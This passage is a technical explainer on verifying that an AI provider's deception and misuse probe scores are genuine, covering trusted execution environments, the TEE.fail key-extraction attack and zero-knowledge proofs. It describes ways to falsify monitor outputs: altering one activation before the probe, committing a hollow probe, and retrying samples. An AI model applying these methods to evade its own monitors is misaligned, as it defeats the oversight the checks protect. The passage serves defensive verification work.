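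Google DeepMind's pilot used a closed model but no probe. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27 that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and that Google couldn't see their test prompts. The model ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. One evaluator, the research institute AVERI, used prompts from the benchmark organization MLCommons that no model had processed before. The other, Singapore's AI safety institute, used a private set of prompts about harmful content in a local context.

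Both sides had to approve the code through software from the nonprofit OpenMined before it ran. Anthropic and the UK institute had rehearsed with the same software in 2024, using the old model GPT-2 and a small public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The Gemini pilot was therefore the first time two organizations put real secrets into the system.

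For a probe, the same setup could produce reference scores for canary inputs. An auditor could load the test requests into the TEE, run the committed model and probe on them, and retrieve the scores without revealing the requests to the provider.

However, keeping the prompts secret doesn't ensure that a score is correct. Trask and colleagues propose letting a company hide parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This protects the evaluator's prompts, but subtraction would meet this standard because it can't send data out, and hidden code could use it to take 0.1 off every score. An auditor therefore has to read the code that computes the score and the code that supplies its activations.

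Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the proposal in several ways. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some code could not be inspected and was not restricted to the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google supplied the model, the cloud and part of the evidence. This arrangement may be good enough for keeping prompts out of training data, but a bank that suspects its provider of falsifying scores would need a verifier outside the provider's control.

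### From one evaluation to every request

A one-off evaluation gives little evidence of which model customers will get the next day. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed benchmark results in a public registry, so that users can check whether they are talking to the model that passed. A provider that wants to prove its probe scores are genuine has to keep every server that answers the deployer in a TEE, through restarts, repairs and updates.

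Companies already do much of this for other purposes, although none of the systems below reports probe scores. Phala, a cloud company, serves open models from attested H200 machines and signs the responses. Adding a probe score to the signed responses would be a small change. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure has a service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that attests both processor and GPU and keeps tamper-proof logs of the software in use, and reports a test serving Llama-3 8B on an H100.

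Every change to the model, probe or settings changes a hash, and someone has to approve the new one. A bank would probably delegate this to an auditor, who could publish the approved hashes in a log that all customers can read. Without such a log, a provider could show one customer a special version with a weakened probe. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay evaluations more than computing costs do. Continuous scoring would require repeating part of that work with every update, unless the provider keeps the probe code separate and rarely changes it.

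The slowdown from the TEE itself depends mostly on the software. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) measured how much a TEE increases the wait for each new token on Nvidia's H200 and B300 GPUs. With software tuned for TEEs, the increase could be as low as 1%. With untuned software, it was about 30% on busy servers and over 100% on servers with few users. Computation inside the GPU runs at full speed, but every command from the processor crosses an encrypted link. Starting a single GPU operation on a B300 took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, so the TEE slows many small operations more than a few large ones. Nvidia gives the same explanation.

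Verma and Drean also work at Tinfoil, which sells this kind of service, though their results are less favorable than the usual claims. The DeepMind pilot's figure of under 5% comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, and the pilot doesn't appear to have measured it. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) found less than 1% added delay, but that was for a 32-billion-parameter model processing long inputs, where the GPU spends most of its time computing.

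Even the higher figures wouldn't matter much for the bank with 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens a month, whose monthly bill is $30 at $3 per million tokens. If the price rises in proportion to the running time, a 7% overhead adds about $2, a 30% overhead adds $9, and a slowdown of 4.9 times, as with the hooks, raises the bill to about $147. The provider also has to reserve and maintain separate servers for customers who want attested scores, and that may cost more than the slowdown.

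Large models raise a further problem because they run on several GPUs. Verma and Drean note that Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, don't encrypt the links between GPUs, while the newer Blackwell GPUs do. In Pour Demain's test, GLM-5.1's activations would therefore have crossed those links unencrypted. Someone with physical access to the machine might be able to read or alter them, and altering a few numbers in the right activation is enough to change a probe score. The largest models also need several machines, and Trask and colleagues leave the attestation of a whole cluster to future work.

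### TEE.fail

TEEs became popular as a way for customers to protect their data from a cloud company's administrators, other customers and hackers. Most of these attackers work through software, but a provider that wants to falsify probe scores may own the building, servers and chips, and can open a server at any time.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that a trusted execution environment offers little protection against someone who has physical access to the server and controls its operating system. They extracted the secret attestation keys from Intel processors that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier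 on Security, 2025) says the attack takes three minutes.

The researchers could use an extracted key to sign any attestation, on any processor. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran GPU programs that appeared to be in a TEE but had no protection. GPU attestation depends on the processor's TEE, as SecurityWeek explains, so breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the GPU's. On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program running inside a TEE.

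A provider with such a key could run a cheap model, invent the scores and send the deployer attestations that pass every check in the table above. A key from one processor would be enough, so the provider wouldn't have to tamper with its whole fleet.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the research covers its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 line, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD takes the same position, according to SecurityWeek. The companies' guarantees therefore don't cover physical attacks by a dishonest provider in its own data center. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future and report that, according to Intel, an update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors.

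Some attacks on TEEs don't require physical access. A timeline from Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's TEEs, and a flaw Google found in February 2025 that let malicious low-level code load on AMD processors. Deployers can defend against these attacks better than against physical ones because chipmakers can often fix the flaws with updates. The attestation includes the firmware version, so the deployer can refuse to connect to a machine that hasn't installed them. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing isn't sufficient on its own to secure a whole system, and advises users to take the remaining risks into account.

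### Keeping the provider away from the chips

The most direct response to TEE.fail is to run the model on machines hosted by an independent cloud company. The provider then can't tamper with the hardware unless someone at the cloud company helps. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE users have since started to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud data center, or to accept only processors on a list. With such a list, a key extracted from a server in the provider's own building would be useless, because that server isn't on it.

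For the largest providers, however, an independent host may be hard to find. Google, for example, develops Gemini and owns the cloud it runs on. A provider may also be reluctant to put its weights on another company's machines, since the cloud company could use the same kind of attack to steal them. Smaller providers that already rent their servers have much less reason to object.

Physical inspection could help if a provider insists on using its own data center. An auditor could seal the servers, put cameras on them and keep the list of accepted processors. The auditor would have to supervise each processor from delivery and remove it from the list if its server is opened without explanation. Annual visits wouldn't be enough, because the attack takes minutes and the extracted key keeps working after the attacker has put everything back. No published trial appears to have tested this approach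 for probe scores or estimated its cost.

Tying the GPU to the machine addresses a narrower problem, which is that a provider could present a genuine GPU from another computer. This is possible because the combined check described in Intel's documentation collects separate evidence from the processor and the GPU, and forwards the GPU's part to Nvidia. To prevent this substitution, Kostal (2026), in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, proposed a format for Azure that treats the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs as a single unit. That version of the draft expired on November 22, 2026. Intel is also working on TDX Connect, which IN2P3's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* describes as binding the processor and GPU in hardware and encrypting the link between them. Verma and Drean expect this kind of hardware encryption to also reduce the overhead, once systems such as Linux support it. None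 of this would stop a provider that has extracted the processor's key if the deployer relies on that key to confirm which GPU is attached.

Canary inputs and spot-check audits don't rely on the chip's keys, so forged attestations don't help a provider pass them. In a working TEE the provider can't read the requests, which makes canaries very hard to recognize. A provider that has broken the TEE can read them, so the deployer should still disguise the canaries.

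The signatures also make a failed canary more useful as evidence. Without them, a provider can deny that it sent the false score, or blame a server that wasn't part of the agreement. A signed score outside the tolerance means that the approved code is faulty, someone has broken the TEE, or the reference score is wrong. The deployer can give the request, the score and the signature to an auditor, who can recompute the score to find the cause.

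In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes a system that does not need chips that both sides trust. The system would record traffic with network taps and commit to the records before anyone draws a sample. Separate machines with no network connection would then recompute the sample. The verifier would not have to trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia to keep their keys safe, but someone would have to install the taps in the provider's data center and make sure that no traffic bypasses them.

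## Proving the score cryptographically

A cryptographic proof would let the deployer check every score without trusting an auditor, a chipmaker or whoever guards the provider's data center. The provider sends the proof as a file with the score, and the deployer's own software checks it, usually in seconds, without access to the weights. But making the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

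Before service begins, the provider publishes commitments to the model and the probe. For each exchange, it then proves a statement like this one:

*The provider knows weights and a probe that match the published commitments, and the agreed computation, run with them on this exchange, gives this score.*

The commitments, the exchange and the score are public. The model's weights, the probe's parameters w and b, the activations and any hidden instructions stay private, but the proof still covers them. If the agreed computation includes hidden tokens, the provider can't leave them out of the score.

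*FlashProve-Next* requires the provider to know the data it makes claims about, meaning that it actually holds that data. Proving only that matching weights exist would not be enough. There are vastly more possible models than 256-bit hashes, so almost any commitment also matches other sets of weights, including some that would give a false score. Nobody can find those weights, so a provider that has to hold its data can't use them in a proof.

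Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, define the three properties that such a proof needs:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the provider follows the procedure, the deployer's software accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the provider can't produce an acceptable proof, whatever it tries, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the deployer learns nothing about the private data except that the statement is true.

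The standard for "negligible" error is much stricter in a cryptographic proof than in a canary test. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates an error of 2^−103 for each step of a proof system for language models, whereas 59 canaries still leave a 5% chance of missing a provider that falsifies 5% of its scores.

### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a check that also works on small matrices. Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 2) and (3, 4), which form the rows of a matrix X. The weight matrix W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the provider reports that the product Y = XW has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12).

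Pick a number z and combine the four entries of Y into

4 + 6z + 10z² + 12z³

If the product is correct, this equals

(1 + 3z²)(2 + 0z) + (2 + 4z²)(1 + 3z)

In each pair of brackets, the first bracket comes from a column of X and the second from a row of W. For z = 10, both expressions give 13,064. If the provider had reported 11 instead of 12 as the last entry, the first expression would give 12,064 and the check would fail.

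A provider that knew in advance that z would be 10 could still cheat by reporting the first row of Y as (14, 5), because 14 + 5·10 equals 4 + 6·10. This false row passes only for z = 10. The difference between a false Y and the true one is a polynomial in z of degree at most 3, which is zero for at most three values of z. If z is chosen at random from N values, a false product passes with probability at most 3/N. Sable draws its random numbers for such checks from about 2^124 values. With 4,096 rows and columns, a false product could pass for up to 2^24 values of z, so the probability would still be below 2^−100.

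Multiplying matrices of that size the ordinary way takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. The check takes about 50 million, because it goes through each matrix only once.

The provider has to commit to all three matrices before it learns z. The deployer could then send z, but most systems instead calculate it by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far, so changing an entry of Y also changes z. Hashing also lets the provider put the whole proof in one file that anyone can check later.

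The deployer can't do the check directly because X and W are secret, so the provider proves that the two expressions agree for the matrices it has committed to. Further random checks reduce this claim to claims about a few numbers, which the provider proves without revealing the rest of the matrices. For zero knowledge, the provider also masks whatever the deployer sees with random numbers.

Two complications affect how closely a proof matches the model that customers normally use. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so engineers have to replace the model's usual floating-point arithmetic with an integer version. They also use lookup tables for functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to express with additions and multiplications, and the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in the table.

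The whole numbers also wrap around at a large prime p. If p were 13, 15 and 2 would count as the same number. Solberg points out that a provider could exploit this to change the computation and still pass, so the proof has to show that no value is large enough to wrap. For a probe, this check prevents a provider from reporting a high score as a low one.

### What the probe adds

A linear probe needs only one more check of the same kind. With token scores s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the provider proves that

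s₁ + z·s₂ + z²·s₃ + … = w·(h₁ + z·h₂ + z²·h₃ + …) + b·(1 + z + z² + …)

For the four-token example with w = (2, −1, 2) and b = −1, both sides equal −260.8 when z = 10. The provider also has to prove that it combined the token scores correctly. A mean needs one sum, while a maximum or a highest rolling mean needs comparisons, which are more work but still minor.

The layers below the probe account for nearly all the computation. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 218 million weights, so 16 layers take about 3.5 billion multiplications per token, or about 850,000 times the probe's 4,096.

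The provider can stop the proof at the probe's layer, just as an escrow holder can stop there when recomputing a score. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026; a different Wang) describes a system that proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments to the activations between layers. With it, a provider could prove only the first 16 of 32 layers and the probe, which would save about half the computation. This is enough for a probe that detects harmful prompts. For a deception probe, the provider has to prove all the layers and the choice of every token, because otherwise another model could have written the text.

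With integer arithmetic, every correct run gives exactly the same probe score, so the deployer doesn't need a tolerance. This also makes yes-or-no verdicts usable. The provider could prove only that the score is below the threshold and keep the score itself secret, which would make it much harder for customers to work out the probe.

### Proofs of explanations

ExpProof is the closest precedent among proofs about a model's inner workings rather than its outputs. Yadav and colleagues designed it to stop a bank from giving false explanations for loan refusals, as in the bouncer problem. It proves that an explanation was computed correctly using LIME, a widely used method that approximates a complicated model with a linear one near a given input. LIME picks random points around the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs. The largest coefficients show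 which features mattered most.

A bank could manipulate the explanation by using one model for decisions and another for explanations, so ExpProof requires the bank to commit to its model's weights and uses the same committed model for both. The bank could also pick supposedly random points that produce a harmless explanation. To prevent this, the bank commits to a random number in advance, the customer sends another, and a hash function generates the points from their sum, so neither side controls them.

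Proving every step of fitting the linear model would take a lot of computation, so Yadav and colleagues instead prove that the bank's finished model is good enough. A companion calculation gives a lower limit on the error of any linear model of this kind, and the proof shows that the error of the bank's model is close to that limit.

In tests on small neural networks, a proof for standard LIME took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was at most 13 KB in size. A linear probe is simpler than LIME in one respect, because it scores a text without random sampling or fitting. But the tests used fully connected networks and random forests trained on standard datasets, and a language model requires far more computation, so the 1.5-minute figure doesn't apply to it.

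### Proofs of reward scores

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, prove something much closer to a probe score. A reward model is a language model that rates another model's answers, usually so that developers can train on the ratings. It processes the prompt and answer like any language model, then multiplies the last token's activation by a vector to get one number:

r = h_last · w_head

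This is a linear probe on the final layer with b = 0, applied only to the last token. Their system proves the layers and this final product together, for reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives average times in seconds on one A100 GPU.

| Step | 1B model, 256 tokens | 3B model, 512 tokens | 8B model, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model on integers | 1.3 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
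| Proving the computation | 6.7 | 14.2 | 20.7 |
| Tying the proof to the committed weights | 37.9 | 94.3 | 154.6 |
| Total, including smaller steps | 49.8 | 122.9 | 206.1 |

Auditors verified the proofs in 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. Three-quarters of the time for the 8B model was spent showing that the weights in the proof were the ones the provider had committed to. The provider has to repeat this step for every request because it depends on that request's random numbers.

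The experiments also showed how a valid proof can accompany the wrong score. Liao and colleagues changed the details attached to an ordinary proof of inference, such as the request number, the model commitment or the settings. The proof remained valid after six kinds of substitution, including the reuse of an old result, because the statement it proved included none of these details. When the researchers added the details to the statement, the verifier rejected every substitution. The statement proved for a probe score should likewise include the request, the response, the layer, the method of combining tokens and the commitment to the probe.

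The VRMaaS proof starts from the vectors that enter the first layer. The request number includes hashes of the prompt and the response, but nothing proves that the vectors came from that text. This gap would be serious for a misuse probe. A provider could receive a request for malware, feed in the vectors for a question about opening hours, and prove the resulting low score. Closing the gap requires verifying that the text was correctly converted to tokens and the tokens to vectors. Solberg's proofs start from the tokens, so they cover the second conversion. A deployer that knows the tokenizer can do the first conversion itself for any text it sees.

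The system also isn't fully zero-knowledge for auditors, who see some values calculated from the weights with every request. It doesn't support scores that combine several tokens, though adding a mean or a maximum should be easy compared with the rest.

Converting the model to integers also changed its scores. For the 8B model, the average difference from the ordinary score was 0.11 with 128 tokens and 2.33 with 1,024. The ordinary and integer versions ranked two answers differently in 2.5% and 6% of cases. The proof guarantees only that the integer version gave this score, so a developer should train the probe on the integer version's activations and set the threshold using that version's scores.

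### What it costs to prove a language model

Proofs have become much faster since 2024. *zkLLM*, published that year, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one run of Llama-2-13B, according to *FlashProve-Next*. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, reduced the proving time for GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller, to under 25 seconds. An earlier system, ZKML, had needed about an hour on 128 processor threads.

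Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that proves the computations of Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 16 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation to be proved. FlashProve hides the weights and processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU by proving 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together. A batch takes almost four minutes, an average of roughly nine seconds per text. By default, a proof covers only the choice of the single token that follows the text.

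Sable proved 4,096 tokens of the open model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Its proofs also cover how the model chose each token and why it stopped. Making a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, depending on the length of the text.

| System | Model | Text proved | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | One run | 803 s | Yes |
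| VRMaaS | 8B reward model | 512 tokens | 206 s | Partly |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |

The systems ran on different GPUs and prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

At public GPU prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If the cost is proportional to length, the bank with 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens a month would pay about $156 a month for proofs, about five times its $30 bill for the model. Proving only the layers below a probe in the middle of the model would roughly halve the cost of the proofs. A bank might well accept this cost for exchanges about large payments, but probably not for all routine questions, such as those about opening hours.

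Sable in its current form is unsuitable for closed models because it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, and the bank would collect that many in two months. Each proof is also large, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and takes 19 seconds to verify on one processor core. For open models, Sable would let a deployer without GPUs check the scores.

Sable's integer model also differs somewhat from the model customers are used to. Its preferred next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. After conversion to integer form, two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Nobody appears to have measured how much this conversion changes the scores of a deception or misuse probe.

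A provider might serve the ordinary model and run the integer version only to make proofs. That would be fine for a probe on prompts. With a deception probe, the integer model would be scoring text that the ordinary model generated, though the two models are similar enough that this may not matter much.

### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

Some researchers save time by proving less. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's inputs. One of its protocols was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for a single pass through Llama-2-7B, but according to the paper, its guarantees are not identical to those of zero-knowledge proofs.

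*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to every activation in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks one number in the model's output at random, asks for all the numbers in the previous layer that went into it, and recalculates it from those. It then picks one of those numbers at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input, so each test follows one path through the model.

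This works because two models that behave differently usually also have different activations in many places. Checking isolated activations would be less reliable, because the differences in the experiments appeared mostly in the later layers. In tests with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method detected every model whose behavior was very different. Several attempts to forge a convincing record also failed. The formal guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, applies only when the provider has used a substantially different model.

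A provider can falsify a probe score with a much smaller change, by running the right model but altering one of the 4,096 numbers in an activation just before the probe reads it. If the corresponding weight in w isn't tiny, this can move the score as far as the provider likes. A verifier following a path back from the score would confirm the probe's arithmetic, then pick one of the 4,096 inputs to check next. The chance of picking the altered one is 1/4,096, so the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. The protocol also reveals weights and activations, which a provider of a closed model wouldn't accept.

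*Seal, Then Sample* also tests only part of a committed record, and it uses a cryptographic proof for each part it picks. With Llama-2-70B, proving 5 of 163 blocks took 1,259 seconds, and only three of those five came from the random sample of internal blocks. A provider that falsified only the block just before the probe would have about a 98% chance of escaping that sample.

### How FlashProve-Next samples a computation

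*FlashProve-Next* is a proposal by a single researcher, Liang Song, for closed models behind an API. It keeps the weights, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning secret, and lets the provider continue using floating-point arithmetic instead of switching to integers.

While the model runs, the provider records the inputs and outputs of each operation. Afterwards it commits to the record, and a hash of the commitment selects the blocks to prove. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded input and checks that the recorded output is within an allowed difference. That difference depends on how much rounding error the hardware and software can produce in that operation. Errors don't build up from block to block, because each check starts from recorded values.

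This method accepted all 392,928 blocks from honest runs of two small models. But with a default setting in PyTorch, a common software library, 2,268 of 3,024 tested results in one model were outside the limits, by up to 31 times. An honest provider that overlooked this setting could not prove its responses.

Blocks that take more computing are more likely to be in the sample. By default there are 315 samples, with 105 each for processing the input, generating the response and choosing tokens. The security guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation in one of the first two groups is wrong, measured by cost, or if at least half of the tokens break the agreed rule for choosing them. The provider or its customers can choose stricter thresholds:

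| Share of wrong computation or tokens that the guarantee covers | Samples | Proving cost compared with default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 |

A provider just below the 50% threshold may still be caught, because a single bad block in the sample makes the proof fail. If 10% of the computation in one group is wrong, 105 samples miss it with probability 0.9^105, or about one in 64,000. But the provider can keep retrying until it gets a favorable sample, as in a spot-check audit without a beacon. In *Seal, Then Sample*, doing so took 12.5 milliseconds. The 315 samples allow for up to 2^64 such attempts, but only against a provider that reaches the threshold.

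*FlashProve-Next* also has a mode in which the customer or an auditor supplies the random number after the provider commits. The provider then can't retry, and 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

Its published timings are for small models. Proving 315 samples for a 152-token exchange with Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as running the model. A newer version with 153 samples and a faster GPU took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as running the model, and its proofs took about 11 seconds to verify. The paper suggests proving at most 1% of responses, so that proving uses no more compute than serving customers. The system would then be a spot-check audit in which a proof replaces the auditor's rerun.

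### Why sampling by cost overlooks the probe

The first version of *FlashProve-Next* doesn't cover external classifiers, though a provider could commit to one separately. Adding a probe as another block would not make the probe's score reliable.

Sampling the blocks that take the most computation more often makes sense against a provider that wants to save money by skipping work. But falsifying a probe score saves nothing, and the probe is one of the smallest computations in the system. In Llama 3.1 8B, a full pass takes about 7.5 billion multiplications per token, and the probe accounts for roughly one in 1.8 million of them. With 210 samples of the computation, the proof would check the probe at any token in only about one response in 8,700, and a provider that can retry would avoid even those checks.

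The proof therefore always has to include the probe's arithmetic for every token, how the scores are combined, and the comparison with the threshold. Proving these steps takes almost no computation compared with proving the sampled blocks. *FlashProve-Next* already includes some other parts of a response in every proof. For example, if the customer asks for output in a fixed format, the proof shows that the model was allowed to choose each token it generated.

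Checking the probe every time still isn't enough, because its input could be false. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token exchange would raise an alarm, and the provider falsifies that token's activation in the layer just before the probe. Checking 105 samples would catch this only about 1% of the time at best, because it affects such a small share of the computation. That figure already accounts for a rule in *FlashProve-Next* that also counts a few later steps as wrong when they depend on a bad block. The probe's arithmetic would be correct and the proof would be valid, but the alarm wouldn't go off.

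To rule this out, the provider has to prove the computation in every layer below the probe, for every token that contributes to the score. That brings the computing required back to the level of Sable or FlashProve, though the deployer can reserve these proofs for exchanges it finds suspicious. Sampled proofs are better suited to checking that the provider hasn't switched to a cheaper model.

Floating-point proofs also reintroduce a tolerance, which a provider can exploit by shifting activations in the direction that lowers the score. With a common 16-bit format, rounding can change each stored number by up to about 0.4%, so an integer proof would be safer for a probe score close to the threshold.

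### Valid proofs of a hollow model

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that even a complete and sound proof may guarantee less than a customer would assume. The paper considers systems such as zkLLM, where the provider publishes the model's architecture, including its size, and commits to secret weights. A dishonest provider can advertise a large model but choose weights that make it behave exactly like a small one.

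A provider can make a small model look like a large one by adding layers that do nothing. A transformer layer adds its results to its input, so a layer that always adds zero passes the input through unchanged. The provider can also make each layer wider while the small model still does all the useful computation. It can then answer customers using only the small model's compute and still prove that the large model would have given the same answers. These proofs are valid because the two models do give the same answers.

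The attack works without breaking the cryptography because a proof shows only that the output came from the committed weights. It doesn't show that those weights are any good or that producing the answer took much computation. Gong and colleagues note that tests of the model's behavior might still expose a provider that exaggerates too much. The attack doesn't apply when the committed weights are already known, such as those of a published open model.

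A hollow probe is even easier to make. The provider could commit to w = 0 and b = −5 and prove, correctly, that every exchange scores −5. A deployer would soon notice identical scores, so a more careful provider would choose a random direction for w and set b low enough that alarms are rare. The scores would vary between exchanges and look ordinary, and every proof would be valid. The provider could also commit to a mostly good probe that it had trained to ignore one embarrassing kind of misuse.

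Zero knowledge makes this harder to discover, because the deployer never sees w. A commitment by itself only guarantees that the provider will keep using the same probe, so someone has to test the probe before the deployer accepts the commitment. An auditor could run the probe on labeled examples and publish the hash of the file tested, or the provider could prove how accurate the committed probe is on a benchmark.

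## Checking that a correctly computed score still detects what it should

Canary tests, audits, attestations and proofs only establish that the reported score is what the agreed probe gives. A provider can pass all of these checks with a weak probe, a threshold chosen to suit itself, or a probe built for an older model. For example, if a misuse probe ranks a malware request above a recipe request only 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%, all its scores can still be computed correctly. To find out how well the probe works, someone has to test it on examples whose true labels are known.

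A provider can unintentionally end up with a weak probe because nobody tested it. Training can also change what a model's activations reveal, so a probe that worked on one version may detect less on the next.

### A private test set

The deployer or an auditor can measure the probe in four steps:

1. Collect exchanges from the deployer's real use, label each one positive (misuse, say) or negative, and keep the set secret from the provider.
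2. Have the provider commit to the model, probe, layer, method of combining tokens and threshold as one numbered version.
3. Run the set through that version, and measure the AUROC and the share of positives it detects at a fixed false positive rate.
4. Require the version number with every score in service, and repeat the test whenever the model or the probe changes.

The deployer could run step 3 through the ordinary API, because the test needs only the scores. But the provider would then have the texts and could recognize them next time. Running the test in a supervised session, on a machine that the auditor wipes afterwards, keeps the texts from the provider so that they can be reused.

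The test examples should come from real use because a probe can detect one kind of lie and miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose deception probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have improved it by 0.108. They advise organizations to choose probes for the specific threats they care about. A bank worried about false statements about fees should test the probe on examples of those statements rather than on a public benchmark of role-played spies.

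Deception is harder to label than misuse, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid this problem by training on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation. For example, if the prompt lists the fees and the model says there are none, anyone can label the exchange from the transcript.

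Wrong labels make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose a share a of the supposed positives are really negatives, a share b of the supposed negatives are really positives, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the scores. A probe whose true AUROC is A will then measure

0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, a probe's score falls from 0.98 to 0.93. Published datasets can have much higher error rates. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran an automated check on part of a public lie detection benchmark, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If the check was right every time, even a perfect probe would score only about 0.77 on that part.

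### How many examples it takes

An AUROC measured on a few hundred examples is a rough estimate. For p positives and n negatives, a standard approximation of its standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (p·n)

At an AUROC of 0.90 with 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard error is 0.023. Suppose the provider updates the model, the auditor tests again with 200 new examples, and the AUROC is now 0.88. The standard error of the difference between two such tests is about 0.032, so a fall of 0.02 or more would happen about 27% of the time even if the true AUROC had not changed.

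The table shows the smallest fall from 0.90 that two tests with separate examples can detect with a 5% risk of error either way.

| Positives and negatives in each test | Standard error at 0.90 | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| 400 of each | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 of each | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| 3,000 of each | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Testing both versions on the same texts makes smaller falls detectable, because the hard examples are then hard both times. If the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference with 100 of each drops to about 0.010, and the smallest detectable fall shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.035. A fall of 0.02 would still be too small to detect reliably. Reusing the texts is another reason to keep the set private.

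Sets of 3,000 positives are rare. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested probes on a version of ChatGPT-4o using 2,610 passages labeled by experts. A fifth of these formed the test set, which had 149 positives and 373 negatives for harassment. That gives a standard error of about 0.018 at an AUROC of 0.90. Labeling is the main expense. Running 6,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens through a model at $3 per million tokens costs $18, but an expert who needs three minutes to label each one will take 300 hours.

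### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC summarizes a probe's performance across all thresholds, but a deployer uses only one. Suppose 10 of a bank's 10,000 monthly exchanges are real misuse. If the probe detects 90% of the misuse at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, it will flag nine real cases and about 100 false alarms a month. The bank should decide how many false alarms its staff can review, then check how much misuse the probe detects at a threshold that produces that many.

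Setting the threshold takes many negatives. If the auditor has 100 and sets the threshold so that exactly one scores above it, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 4.7%. With 10,000 negatives, of which 100 score above the threshold, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Negatives are at least easy to collect, since nearly all of a bank's traffic is harmless.

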